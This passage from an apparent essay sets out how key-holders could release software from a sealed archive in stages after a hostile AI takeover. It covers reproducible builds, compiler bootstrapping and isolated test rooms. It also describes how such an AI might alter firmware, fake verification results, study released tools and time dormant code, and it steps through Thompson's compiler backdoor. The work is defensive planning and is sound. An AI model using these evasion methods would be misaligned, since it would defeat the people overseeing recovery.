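The smallest release that is useful to the public exposes two-thirds of the archive. A random half of the archive, 35 components, couldn't run any of the three programs. Later releases are smaller. If the key-holders start with the water pumps, hospital records add 15 components and payroll then adds 9. Gans assumes a steady link between the size of a release and the chance of detecting harm. That link is unlikely to hold for software, because a somewhat larger release may add nothing until it completes a closure and a whole program starts to work.

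The starting set contains a loader that brings the operating system into memory, the operating system's core, a few drivers, and simple tools for copying and checking files. It can be as small as a few megabytes, and programmers can in principle build the rest from an even smaller seed. The set gives technicians a working computer on which they can examine and install everything else, though it has no software for treating patients or pumping water.

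Even the starting set isn't complete by itself. It needs a processor, electricity and firmware, the permanent software stored on a machine's own chips. The count of 12 components doesn't include the firmware, which would be the hardest part to check. If technicians load the set onto a computer from outside the archive, its closure includes firmware that the AI may have altered. They can avoid this only by releasing some of the archive's own computers at the same time.

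Written lists of dependencies also tend to miss things. A program may need the correct time from a server, check its licence over the internet, or rely on a password that only one administrator remembers. The keepers can find many of these gaps before sealing the archive by installing the proposed release on a blank machine without a network and trying a realistic task, such as admitting a fictional patient. If the task fails, they can add what is missing. Otherwise, key-holders may discover the gap during a crisis and have to open another part of the archive in a hurry.

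Some programs have more than one possible closure. If the records program works with either of two databases, for example, the keepers might prefer the closure with fewer components or the one that shares less with other programs.

### Restarting a power grid

Power grid engineers face the same difficulty, because most large power stations need electricity to start. The stations' pumps, fans and control systems normally take it from the grid. After a total blackout, operators begin with black-start stations, which can start without an outside supply. Many are hydroelectric plants, where a battery or small diesel generator can provide enough power to open the water gates. Others are gas turbines with their own diesel starters.

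The operators use the first station to energise a line to a larger station, whose pumps and fans can then start. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand have to stay in balance and a sudden large load could shut the grid down again. They may build several separate islands of supply this way. They join two islands only when their voltages and frequencies match and their alternating currents are in step.

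The order depends partly on what the grid needs. A large power station may get electricity before a hospital that has its own generator, because the station will soon be able to supply a whole city. Key-holders could have similar reasons to equip a computer workshop before most hospitals, though that would be harder to explain to the public.

Separate islands also limit the damage from a mistake. If one collapses, the others can keep running, but once operators join two islands, a fault in one can bring down both. Connecting two rebuilt computer networks carries the same risk, because an undetected AI in one can use the connection to reach the other. The key-holders should therefore treat the connection as a separate stage, with its own test and decision, even though it releases nothing from the vault.

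However, a failed first attempt is easier to recover from with a grid than with an archive. Operators can usually try the black start again with the same station, and no adversary learns from the failure how to defeat them.

### Rebuilding a directory from one machine per domain

A company's directory lists its users and computers and what each may do. Many organisations use Microsoft's Active Directory, which runs on servers called domain controllers. A large organisation may divide its directory into several domains, which together make up a forest. If an attacker corrupts the forest, staff may be unable to log in anywhere, and the company may not know which accounts to trust.

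Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* tells administrators to start by restoring one controller in the forest's root domain, because that domain holds the most powerful administrator groups and helps maintain trust among the other domains. They then restore one controller in each remaining domain from a backup, reconnect the restored controllers to the network, and add the global catalog, a searchable index of the whole forest, to a controller in the root domain. Administrators can then bring back the other controllers by copying the directory from the restored ones.

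In a manual, the software company Quest calls restoring a single controller in each domain safer than restoring many from backup, because administrators have few enough backups to check each one for corrupted or unwanted data. But it takes longer, and an entire domain depends on one successful restoration. An archive with a small first stage involves the same trade-off, since the key-holders can check everything in that stage thoroughly but need a second copy in case the first one fails.

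Commvault's *Manual runbook steps for Active directory forest recovery* warns that restored controllers may pick up the old directory's corruption again if they can communicate with it. It tells administrators to confirm that the recovery network is fully separate, and it includes optional pauses for checking the restored data before continuing.

Microsoft's *Appendix A* lists further tasks, including removing records of old controllers and resetting important passwords. One of these passwords belongs to the krbtgt account, whose key protects the digital tickets that users present to prove who they are. An intruder who copied that key before the recovery could forge tickets for the rebuilt system, even if every restored file were perfect. A recovery archive needs similar steps for any secret the AI might have read, and technicians have to carry them out before they connect the new machines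 to anything.

Restoring only part of a forest can cause its own problems. Microsoft warns that recovering a single domain makes it particularly difficult to rebuild the global catalog. Catalog servers elsewhere in the forest hold copies of that domain's records, and some may be newer than those in the backup. Key-holders could have the same problem if they restored one hospital's systems to an old state while other hospitals held newer records about its patients. Even if the release contained every program it needed, its data would conflict with the other hospitals' records.

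Microsoft notes that a company restoring the whole forest loses every user, computer and change added since the last trusted backup, and says that in many cases a full recovery should be the last option. Thousands of companies use Active Directory, so this order of recovery has more practical relevance than the writing on civilizational archives. But it only works if administrators can obtain clean servers and a network they control, which key-holders might not have.

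### Where to make the cuts

Key-holders should first decide what people need to be able to do, then identify the components this requires and everything those components depend on. Components that depend on each other belong in the same stage. In Active Directory's usual configuration, for example, domain controllers find one another through the Domain Name System, which translates names into network addresses, but the directory stores those names and addresses. Neither would be useful if released without the other.

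For the 70-component archive, a sensible plan would be to release the starting set (12 components) on a few of the vault's own computers, then the common base with the water-pump program (34), then hospital records (15), and finally payroll (9). If hospital records are much more urgent, the key-holders can release them before the water-pump program, but the first useful release would then expose 9 more components.

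The common base needs the most careful testing. A hidden alteration there would affect the pumps, the hospitals and the payroll, and the key-holders couldn't correct it by being cautious with the last 24 components. They should test the base on isolated machines before anyone relies on it, and keep a sealed copy after the release. Dividing the last 24 components into many small stages, each with a 30-day wait, makes little sense if the 46 that matter most were released together after a brief check.

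The harm from exposing the base also depends on whether it was ever secret. If it is open-source software, the AI can probably study it already, so a leak would reveal little. The main dangers are then that the base will be altered or installed on bad machines. If the archive contains private keys or a specially written operating system, a leak could do lasting harm, so the keepers should store those parts on separate disks.

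The keepers could also store a second starting set and common base, written by different people, for use in later stages. In the example, this adds 40 components and probably new versions of the three programs. The second set would be expensive to build and maintain, and the two bases might still share a flaw in the processor or firmware. But without it, every later release depends on the same 40 components that the AI has been able to examine since the pumps came back on.

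## Releasing verification tools before software

Key-holders can help people before they release any software images, because many copies of ordinary software would survive a disaster outside the vault, on old installation discs, backup tapes and computers unplugged in time. Their owners wouldn't know which copies the AI had altered. If a hospital can show that its old disc is identical to the vault's copy, it may not need the vault's copy. In the example with nine key-holders, they release verification tools in stage 1 so that owners can make this check.

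The tools prove different things, and none of them proves that a program is safe.

| Tool | What a successful check proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the archived one | Whether the archived file is safe |
| Public key | Somebody with the private key signed the file | Whether the signer was honest and the key still secret |
| Checking program | The file passes the tests in the program | Anything the tests leave out, and whether the machine reports the true result |
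| Build instructions | The image came from a particular source code and compiler | Whether the source code and compiler are sound |
| Small starting program | Technicians can build a compiler without relying on a ready-made one | Whether the source code, firmware and processor are sound |

A list of hashes covers only the files that existed when the keepers wrote it. With a public key, people can check files that the keepers sign later, such as a repaired driver or a notice that stage 2 has begun. However, somebody then has to keep the private key both usable and secret throughout the crisis. The operators of the internet's naming system take on this work for their root key, publishing the public half and keeping the private half locked away.

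### A library that publishes only hashes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already keeps software in custody and publishes the hashes separately. Its National Software Reference Library began in 1999 at the request of the FBI and two other US bodies, according to *Unique File Identification in the National Software Reference Library*. NIST's *NSRL Introduction* describes a collection of software packages, a database about their files, and a public set of hashes that NIST updates every three months. Police mostly use the hashes to save time. An examiner compares the files on a seized computer with the list, sets aside files from known products, and looks through the rest.

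According to NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency buys most of the software it hashes, stores it in an evidence locker and doesn't lend it out. Anyone can download the hashes for free and check their digital signature. Because NIST keeps the originals, it can trace each hash to a particular package, which helps make the hashes acceptable as evidence in court. The people who run a recovery archive should also keep the original behind every hash they publish, or they will have no way to settle a dispute about one.

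NIST deliberately calls the files "known" rather than "known good". The list includes hacking tools, and several investigators have reported false alarms on about a dozen files. The hashes were correct, but NIST believes that somebody had marked every file in certain hacking tools as malicious, even though harmless programs use a few of the same files.

The library also lets outsiders study software they can't have. A researcher submits a program, and NIST's staff review it, run it on the collection and return the results. The computers have no outside network connection, and the program may not alter the original files or copy any part of them into its results. Archive keepers could offer a similar service in a crisis, for example by searching the sealed images for a newly discovered flaw and publishing what they find. They would have to review submissions much more strictly than NIST does,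 because a hostile AI could write one, and they should run each program on a spare copy of the images.

### Checking on a machine that nobody trusts

A police examiner can check a seized disk on a laboratory computer, but after a disaster people may have only the suspect machine. A compromised machine can display "match" whatever the file contains. If the hashes are public, the AI can look up the correct value and display it without computing anything.

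The keepers could make this harder by choosing a random number and asking for a single hash of that number followed by the file. The AI couldn't look up the answer, so the machine would need access to the real file to compute it. But the AI could keep a clean copy on the disk for such tests and run an altered one the rest of the time. More generally, a program can't reliably check a machine that controls the program's inputs.

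Technicians therefore need to read the file on another device. A suitable one would be a simple board made before the trouble began, with no radio or network connection and a screen large enough to show one hash. The hashing program can be very small. StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping*, a tutorial from a project that builds Linux software from source code, lists one of about 10 kilobytes. An optical disc has no processor, so it is a better way to carry files between machines than a modern disk drive, whose own processor and firmware could supply clean data to the checker and altered data later.

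Several devices are safer than one if they are different. Suppose each of three devices has a 20% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance of a common cause, such as a flaw in a chip that all three use, the figure rises to nearly 6%. A fourth device with the same chip would barely reduce it.

The correct hashes should be printed on paper, which an AI can't alter from a distance. A hash made with SHA-256, a common current method, is 64 characters long. At 50 hashes to a page, a list covering the 37,679 source packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, would fill about 750 pages. The keepers could instead print only the hash of the list, which takes one line. Technicians would then use the printed hash to check a digital copy of the list, and use the list to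 check the files.

People also have to compare all 64 characters of the hash, which nobody could match by trial and error. If a technician compares only the first eight, an attacker can keep making trivial changes to a malicious file until those eight match. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make within minutes.

Hashing methods can also become less secure over time. NIST's library has long used two older methods, MD5 and SHA-1. *Unique File Identification* calculated that even if the library doubled in size every year, it would take more than 50 years for two of its files to share a SHA-1 hash by chance. But researchers have since learned to create such pairs on purpose with either method. Someone contributing to an archive before it is sealed could therefore hand over a harmless file and keep a malicious one with the same hash. NIST announced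 the addition of SHA-256 in its *National Software Reference Library Reference Dataset Version 3* (2023). Keepers could print two hashes for each file, made with different modern methods, in case one method is broken while the vault is closed.

### Rebuilding an image from its source code

Build instructions can help reveal whether someone altered an image before the keepers hashed it. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the binary file that a computer runs. Most people install the binary without knowing whether it came from the published source. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate an identical file, bit for bit. If several groups rebuild an archived image and all get the keepers' hash, an intruder can't have altered the image by tampering with the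 keepers' build machine alone.

A successful rebuild can replace a release. A group with an intact copy of the source code can build the image and compare its hash with the one from the vault. If the hashes match, the group has the archived software without anyone opening stage 2.

Testers have to rebuild the files that people install, because building a program twice and getting the same result shows only that it can be reproduced. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the technique, points out that testers can detect a compromised build system only by recreating the official file. Debian's testers now attempt this for most of the system, and Levsen, who has worked on the project since 2014, reported their results in May 2026. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises similar attempts elsewhere. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues) tested popular Python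 packages with two rebuilding tools. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that were reproducible when first released.

| What the testers tried to rebuild | Identical results | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's current release, same machines | 95.6% | Levsen |
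| Security updates to the current release, same machines | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Older versions of Android apps | About 78% | Nanni and colleagues |
| Python packages | 15.4% and 19.1% | Dietrich and colleagues |

Debian's reproducibility rate was already high in October 2025, when an older test by Reproducible Builds found 96.3% of the next release's source packages reproducible on the same kind of machine. In 2026, Debian began enforcing the standard. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian's software would block new packages that testers can't reproduce, along with existing packages that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers accepted that there would be exceptions.

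Even 97.2% is low for a system that needs all its parts. If each of the 46 components in the water-pump release independently had that chance of matching, all 46 would match only 27% of the time. The keepers can improve the odds by choosing components that already reproduce. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds' *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* noted that testers had reproduced every package in a small basic installation of Debian's development version.

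Mismatches are usually harmless. According to Levsen's slides, most come from dates and folder names that the build process copies into the finished file. But a malicious mismatch is easy to overlook. Dietrich and colleagues built a tool that ignores certain differences, which let them accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the Python rebuilds that used equivalent source code. Technicians would have to trust the tool's rules about which differences don't matter.

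The Android testers could rebuild only 83% of the old versions, although 94% of those came out identical. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. The May report from Reproducible Builds describes another case, in which the text-search program grep matched on one server but not on another because its build process downloads translations from the internet. The keepers therefore need to seal everything a build uses along with the instructions, and test the instructions offline in the same way as the programs.

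### A compiler that inserts a backdoor

Independent groups can all get the same wrong answer if they use the same corrupt compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to corrupt a compiler without leaving any trace in its source code:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords at login, and adds a secret password whenever it compiles that program.
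2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes into any new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once, keeps the binary and restores the original source.

The source code is now clean, so reading it reveals nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupt binary produces another corrupt compiler. *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, reports that Thompson actually carried out the attack. A colleague discovered it because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. A more careful attacker might not leave that clue.

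If keepers had unknowingly sealed a compiler like this, its hash would match and its signature would be valid. Every login program rebuilt with it could then let the attacker in.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect the attack with a second compiler. Call the archived compiler A and the second one T. T should come from different authors, but it can be slow and crude. In the simplest case, A's makers built it from its own source code with an earlier copy of itself. A technician then does the following:

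1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, A1, should behave as A's source says it should, but its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with the archived A, byte for byte.

If A matches its source code, A and A1 are two translations of the same code, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same program, and A2 should be identical to A. If A contains changes that aren't in its source code, A2 won't contain them, and the two files will differ. If A's makers built it with another compiler, the technician compiles that compiler's source code in step 1 and uses the result in step 2.

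Wheeler proved that a match means the binary corresponds to its source code, if certain assumptions hold. He also tried the method on four compilers, including a small one that had been deliberately corrupted and GCC, which compiles much of the world's free software.

For an archive, the most doubtful assumption is that T doesn't contain the same hidden changes as A. T can have other faults, as long as they don't affect this compilation. An AI that has spread across the world might have corrupted every compiler in use, so T would ideally come from a computer that has been unplugged since before the AI existed. Somebody also has to read A's source code, because a backdoor written openly into it would pass the test.

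### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Technicians can also avoid ready-made compilers by building their own from a program small enough to check by hand. The usual choice is hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the bytes they represent. StageX's version is 181 bytes long and fills about five lines when printed as digits, so two people can check it against a printed copy without a hash.

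With hex0, a technician can turn a page of digits into a slightly more convenient translator, use that to build a better one, and continue up to a simple C compiler. At this stage, StageX's tools occupy about 2 megabytes. These tools are then used to build a series of larger compilers, including GCC 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0, because the oldest version can't compile the newest directly. The finished set of 64-bit tools occupies about a gigabyte, and StageX uses it to build more than 300 packages.

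People may have to trust more code than the size of the seed suggests. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reported in 2023 that more than 22,000 packages in this free operating system had been traced back to a 357-byte program. It also acknowledged that the process still used a ready-made 25-megabyte program to run the builds, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, and that the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) still had to be dealt with.

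Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) show developers still arguing about the kernel in June 2026. One had written a system that builds GCC 4.7 from a tiny seed in two and a half minutes on a 64-bit machine. Another objected that this system needs a running Linux kernel, and said that only live-bootstrap, a related project, could do without one, and only on 32-bit x86 processors. Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues write in *parts.rst* that live-bootstrap uses a tiny seed to start the machine and build its own small kernel before anything else.

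A third developer suggested that one group could take the slow route, without an existing kernel, and publish the resulting hashes. Everyone else could take the faster route and compare their hashes with the published ones. This would suit an archive well, because the keepers could take the slow route and print the hashes before sealing the archive, and technicians could take the fast route during the crisis.

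*StageX* claims that its method eliminates Thompson's attack entirely, which is too strong. Its builders start from the seed on a computer already running Linux, and a corrupt kernel could interfere with the build. To reduce this risk, at least two maintainers build each package on different hardware and sign it only if their hashes match, following the principle of "No trust in a single human or computer" (Grove and Vick, 2026).

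Neither a tiny seed nor a second compiler protects against compromised hardware. Thompson warned that an attacker could use the same trick in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where it would be much harder to detect. A PC's firmware also runs before any seed does. In *Practicalities*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, anton (2024) suggests replacing the firmware with coreboot, a free alternative, but notes that coreboot runs on only some machines and that somebody has to build it in a trustworthy way too. These risks are another reason to do the first builds on the vault's own computers.

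The seed is also useless without the source code of everything built on it. If clean public copies of that code survive, the key-holders can release just the seed, the build instructions and a list of source hashes, which would together fit on a single disc. Otherwise they have to release the source code as well, and stage 1 includes much of the software that was supposed to be held back.

### What an adversary learns from the tools

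Nobody can reconstruct an unknown file from its hash, but an adversary with copies of all public software can hash each copy and check which values are on the keepers' list. NIST notes that people can use its hashes to look for particular files as well as to rule out known ones. The AI could use the keepers' list to learn which version of an operating system the rebuilt hospitals will run, much as it could from a leaked image.

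How much this helps the AI depends on what it could have guessed anyway. If the vault might hold any of 20 versions, the list lets the AI concentrate on one of them. If everybody already expected the keepers to choose the latest stable version of Debian, the AI learns very little.

The keepers can hide their choice by publishing hashes for all 20 versions and for thousands of programs that aren't in the vault. NIST's library is already similar to such a list because it tries to cover software that sells well. But a long list would include versions with known flaws, so people who found a match would still have to ask whether to install the file.

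They could also add a long random number to each file before hashing it, then publish the hashes and keep the numbers secret, so that the AI can't test its own copies against the list. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Once the key-holders release the numbers, anyone can check a file and confirm that the list hasn't changed since publication. Until then, honest people can't check their software either.

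The other tools can reveal much more. If a checking program looks for signs of tampering, the AI can run it privately and keep revising its changes until they pass. Build instructions for specially written software might expose the software's structure and the processors it will run on. The key-holders should give such tools only to technicians who use them on isolated devices, though copies may eventually leak.

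### Publishing hashes before any disaster

If plain hashes reveal so little, the keepers could publish them years before a disaster, without a vote. The best argument for publishing early is that a list first released during a crisis would have to travel through networks the AI may control. The AI could circulate its own version, and people would have nothing to compare it with. If hundreds of libraries already had the list on paper, a forgery would be much easier to expose.

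Early publication also lets outsiders test the archive while the keepers can still repair it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody contaminated an image before sealing, that opening the contaminated archive would mean 300 days without systems, and that independent rebuilding would detect 80% of such cases. Under the formula for a pilot stage, with no loss from the test itself, rebuilding justifies up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 days of delay. If it takes longer than that in a crisis, the key-holders should skip it. In peacetime, rebuilding delays nobody because no one is waiting for the software.

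The rebuilders would have to be independent. The developer of Debian's status-checking program hesitated to show how many parties had reproduced a package, because three web addresses might belong to only two operators. Levsen's plans include transparency logs, public records that make it hard for an operator to change an old entry unnoticed. These logs would help before a disaster, but people might not be able to reach them afterwards, so the keepers would still need paper records.

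The disadvantage is that the AI would have years instead of days to study the listed versions. This matters less for open-source software, which was never secret, and defenders would have the same years to find and fix flaws. Keepers would have to print a new list whenever they replaced an image, but NIST's quarterly updates suggest this is manageable. For secret or specially written software, they could publish commitments. On balance, keepers should publish plain hashes of open-source components in advance, along with their public keys and the starting program.

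Stage 1 would then contain the tools worth holding back, such as the secret random numbers, the programs that look for tampering, the list of recommended versions and some of the vault's checking devices. It would also need a test that could fail. For example, five teams in different countries could each build the starting set from the seed, carry the results on optical discs to the checking devices, and compare the hashes with the printed list. The key-holders could vote on stage 2 only if all five teams' hashes matched the list.

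If outsiders had successfully rebuilt the same set from the same source code and instructions before the disaster, an unexplained mismatch now would suggest a problem with a team's machines. The key-holders would then know not to install anything from the vault on that kind of machine until somebody had found the cause.

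## Opening a sacrificial copy first

If all five teams' hashes match in stage 1, the key-holders can vote on stage 2 and open a sacrificial copy. They open it to learn whether the archived material is clean and whether the place where people will use it is safe.

A single test can't easily show both whether an archive is sound and whether the place where it is opened is safe. Suppose technicians install an archived image on a hospital's computer, connect it to the hospital's network, and find a week later that one of the programs has changed. Something hidden in the image may have changed it, or the AI may have reached it from another machine on the network. In the first case, the key-holders should distrust every copy made from the same original. In the second, the archive may be sound, and they need a safer place to open it.

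Technicians should therefore begin with an isolation test, running the copy on one of the vault's computers in a room with no outside connection. If it misbehaves there, the fault must lie in the archived material or the vault's hardware. If it passes, they can run a contact test by installing the same image on the kind of machine and network that stage 3 will use, while the isolated copy keeps running for comparison. If the connected copy changes and the isolated one doesn't, the new machine or network is the likely cause.

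Hidden code that acts only when it finds a network would produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, technicians can set up another machine in the same place, running a system they built from the stage 1 seed. If that system changes too, the place is probably unsafe. If only the archived image changes, they still can't be sure of the cause, because the AI might recognise the image and leave the other system alone.

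### Setting up an isolated room

Companies already do something like the isolation test after a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. They restore their backups in an isolated recovery environment, a separate set of machines where staff can check the restored systems before anyone relies on them. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a NIST draft that was open for comment until September, recommends restoring copies to an isolated or air-gapped environment instead of directly to the machines that will use them. It also describes the less secure option of giving those machines temporary read-only access to the copy. Key-holders should refuse this option, because a compromised machine could leak everything it reads.

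Machines can send signals across an air gap through light, sound or heat, so the draft recommends keeping the isolated equipment well away from everything else. It also recommends separate power circuits, no wireless hardware and no open data ports.

Companies that sell recovery services have published more detailed procedures. *Isolated Recovery Environments* (Rye, 2025) describes a design from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which the isolated environment shares no accounts or permanent network links with a company's normal systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a similar design, but it needs a working cloud, which key-holders might not have.

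Technicians opening an archive could adapt these procedures as follows:

1. Choose a copy. AWS starts with the newest backup that predates the earliest sign of an intrusion, and moves to an older one if that fails its checks. Keepers who seal a new edition of the archive each year could do the same.
2. Carry the copy into the room on an optical disc, and never take anything from the room back to the vault. Rye's design can enforce a one-way rule with a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.
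3. Compute the hashes on a separate checking device and compare them with the printed list. Rye also compares the size and structure of the files with those of earlier backups.
4. Scan the copy with several tools. Rye combines signature scanning, which looks for known malicious code, with behavioural analysis, which looks for suspicious actions.
5. Install the image in a quarantine zone, where machines can't communicate with one another, and use it for realistic work. Rye lets administrators reach these machines only through a console, from one dedicated workstation.
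6. Watch the machine for the agreed period, then read its disk on the checking device and compare the hashes again.
7. Quarantine or destroy the copy. In Rye's design, a system that passes moves to a clean zone and can go into service. Technicians opening an archive should install a fresh copy for stage 3 instead, in case the tested one picked up something during the test.

Choosing the copy is difficult because an intruder may have been present long before the earliest sign. For this reason, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend keeping recovery copies for much longer than ordinary backups. If several vaults hold copies of the chosen edition, the key-holders could draw lots shortly before the test to pick one, so that somebody who had tampered with one copy couldn't arrange for a different one to go to the test room.

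AWS points out that a successful restore shows only that a backup is readable, and that no single check catches everything. A scanner can recognise known ransomware but may miss an attacker's changes to legitimate code or data. Tests designed for a particular program can find some of these changes. For example, if the archive contains hospital software that calculates drug doses, pharmacists could work out 200 doses by hand and compare them with the software's results.

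Technicians should usually quarantine a copy that fails rather than destroy it. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016) warn in NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* that a hasty recovery can destroy forensic evidence or alert the adversary. Investigators need the failed copy to find out whether the other copies have the same fault. They can store its disk in a sealed container, well away from the vault, and destroy it when they have finished.

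### The risk that remains after a pass

In the pilot example, a clean result from a test that catches 70% of cases lowered a 20% risk of contamination to about 7%. Of 1,000 archives, 200 would be contaminated, and the test would catch 140 of them and miss 60. With no false alarms, the 800 clean archives would also pass, so 60 of the 860 that passed, or about 7%, would be contaminated.

With *p* for the chance of contamination and *s* for the share of cases the test catches, the general formula is

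risk after a pass = *p* × (1 − *s*) / [*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

How much another test helps depends on whether it misses the same kinds of contamination as the test before it. If it does, it will miss the same 60 archives. If its misses are independent, it will catch 70% of those 60, leaving 18.

| Tests passed | Contaminated archives among those that passed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
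| One | 60 of 860 | 7.0% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 60 of 860 | 7.0% |
| Two with partly shared blind spots (the second catches 30% of what the first missed) | 42 of 842 | 5.0% |
| Two with independent blind spots | 18 of 818 | 2.2% |

Two scanners that look for known malicious code probably have nearly the same blind spots, even if different companies make them. Running an image and rebuilding it from source share fewer blind spots. Two teams could do these checks at the same time on separate copies, so the key-holders would wait only for the slower team.

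False alarms barely change the risk after a pass, but they make a failure much weaker evidence of contamination. If the test also fails 10% of clean archives, the risk after a pass rises from 7.0% to 7.7%. But 80 clean archives now fail along with the 140 contaminated ones, so a failed archive has only a 64% chance of being contaminated. That is still far too high to proceed, but the archive has a fair chance of being sound, so it is worth investigating further.

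People waiting for their computers will probably take "passed" to mean "clean". Bartock and colleagues describe recovery as a gradient and warn that badly chosen measurements can create a false sense of recovery. The key-holders should therefore publish the estimated risk with the result, even though the 20% and the 70% are partly guesses.

### Copies that nobody has tested

The key-holders destroy or quarantine the copy they test, so they need to know what its result implies for the others. If somebody contaminated the original before the keepers copied it, every copy has the same fault, and a pass on one lowers the risk for all of them to 7%. If the copies were contaminated separately after they went to different vaults, a pass on one reveals almost nothing about the rest, and their risk stays at 20%.

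A failure in one copy should worry the key-holders much more than a pass should reassure them. Somebody may have contaminated the original, which would affect every copy, or a single copy may have been contaminated later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the original was contaminated and, if it wasn't, an 11% chance for each copy. Each copy then has about a 20% chance of being contaminated. If one copy passes, the risk for an untested copy falls only to about 14%. If it fails, that risk rises to about 56%, because there is then an even chance that the fault was in the original.

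If the sacrificial copy passes its test, hashes can help apply that result to the untested copies. If the files on an untested copy match the printed list, nobody has altered them since the keepers printed it. Any contamination in those files must predate the list, so the tested copy would have had it too. But the hashes don't cover the computers stored beside the files, and somebody could have tampered with the machines delivered to only one vault.

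Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend scanning every recovery copy if possible, or otherwise scanning some and recording which. Key-holders should follow the second recommendation, because scanning every copy would mean opening every vault, including the reserve. They should also record each copy's history, including when it left the original and who has handled it since, so they can judge which untested copies most resemble the tested one.

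### How long to watch

Contaminated software may do nothing unusual for some time after installation. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that many companies and governments used to manage their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, had signed the updates with its own key, so checking the signature would not have revealed the code. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the code stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation.

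A one-week test could have ended while the code was still dormant. A 30-day test would have outlasted the dormancy, but the technicians might still have missed what the code did next. The signatures on the infected updates date from March to May 2020. According to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems that June, and the company learned of the attack only on 12 December, when FireEye told it. By then, customers had been running the infected program for months. The code might have done even less in an isolated room, because it received its commands over the internet.

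Two weeks was also one group's choice, and others could wait longer. With a 20% chance of contamination and an avoidable loss of 280 days, the formula for a pilot stage gives 0.2 × 0.01 × 280 = 0.56 days of justified delay for each additional percentage point of detection. An extra day of watching is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of detection by about 1.8 points. Watching for 30 days instead of 14 would have to raise it by about 29 points, for example from 41% to 70%. A gain that large is plausible if many kinds of hidden code become active in the third or fourth week, but the longer wait is hard to justify if most of them act sooner or much later.

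As with rebuilding from source code, the keepers can avoid the delay by testing before any disaster. They could run a copy of each new edition in an isolated room for a year. During a crisis, the technicians would need to check that the hashes still matched, test the vault's hardware, and then start the contact test. The early test would miss code that waits for an event that happens only in a crisis.

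Technicians can also leave the isolated copy running after stage 3 begins. Suppose it started 30 days before the stage 3 machines and contains code that waits 45 days after installation. The code will activate in the isolated room when the stage 3 machines have been running for only 15 days. If the technicians notice, they have 30 days to disconnect those machines. Code that waits for a calendar date would activate everywhere at once, but technicians can trigger it early by setting the clock on another isolated machine a month ahead. Neither method works against an adversary that chooses its moment by watching what the key-holders do.

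Some work can go ahead during the wait. AWS rebuilds a company's infrastructure while investigators are still checking the backups, and only the restored data has to wait for approval. The key-holders could likewise use the 30 days to prepare rooms, power supplies and empty machines for stage 3.

### Testing in contact with real machines

Software can pass every laboratory check and still fail once customers receive it. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sends its customers' computers frequent small updates to help them recognise new attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to Windows machines around the world without trying it on a small group first. CrowdStrike (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC, and SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes the company as saying it withdrew the update at 05:27.

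Those 78 minutes were enough to cause a global outage. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault went undetected. Updates of this type had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied values for only 20. During development, testers put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never looked for the missing value. The first updates sent to customers also had a wildcard there and worked. The program that checked new updates was written on the wrong assumption that the software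 would supply all 21 values. The July update was the first to look for something specific in the 21st field, and the machines crashed when they tried to read the missing value.

The development tests, the checking program and the earlier updates all had the same blind spot, so each new success added very little evidence. Yet CrowdStrike (2024) says in its preliminary review that it released the update because of the original testing, its trust in the checking program and the success of earlier updates. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the company had relied on the checking program instead of trying the updates on machines like its customers'. A trial on a few such machines would probably have exposed the fault almost at once.

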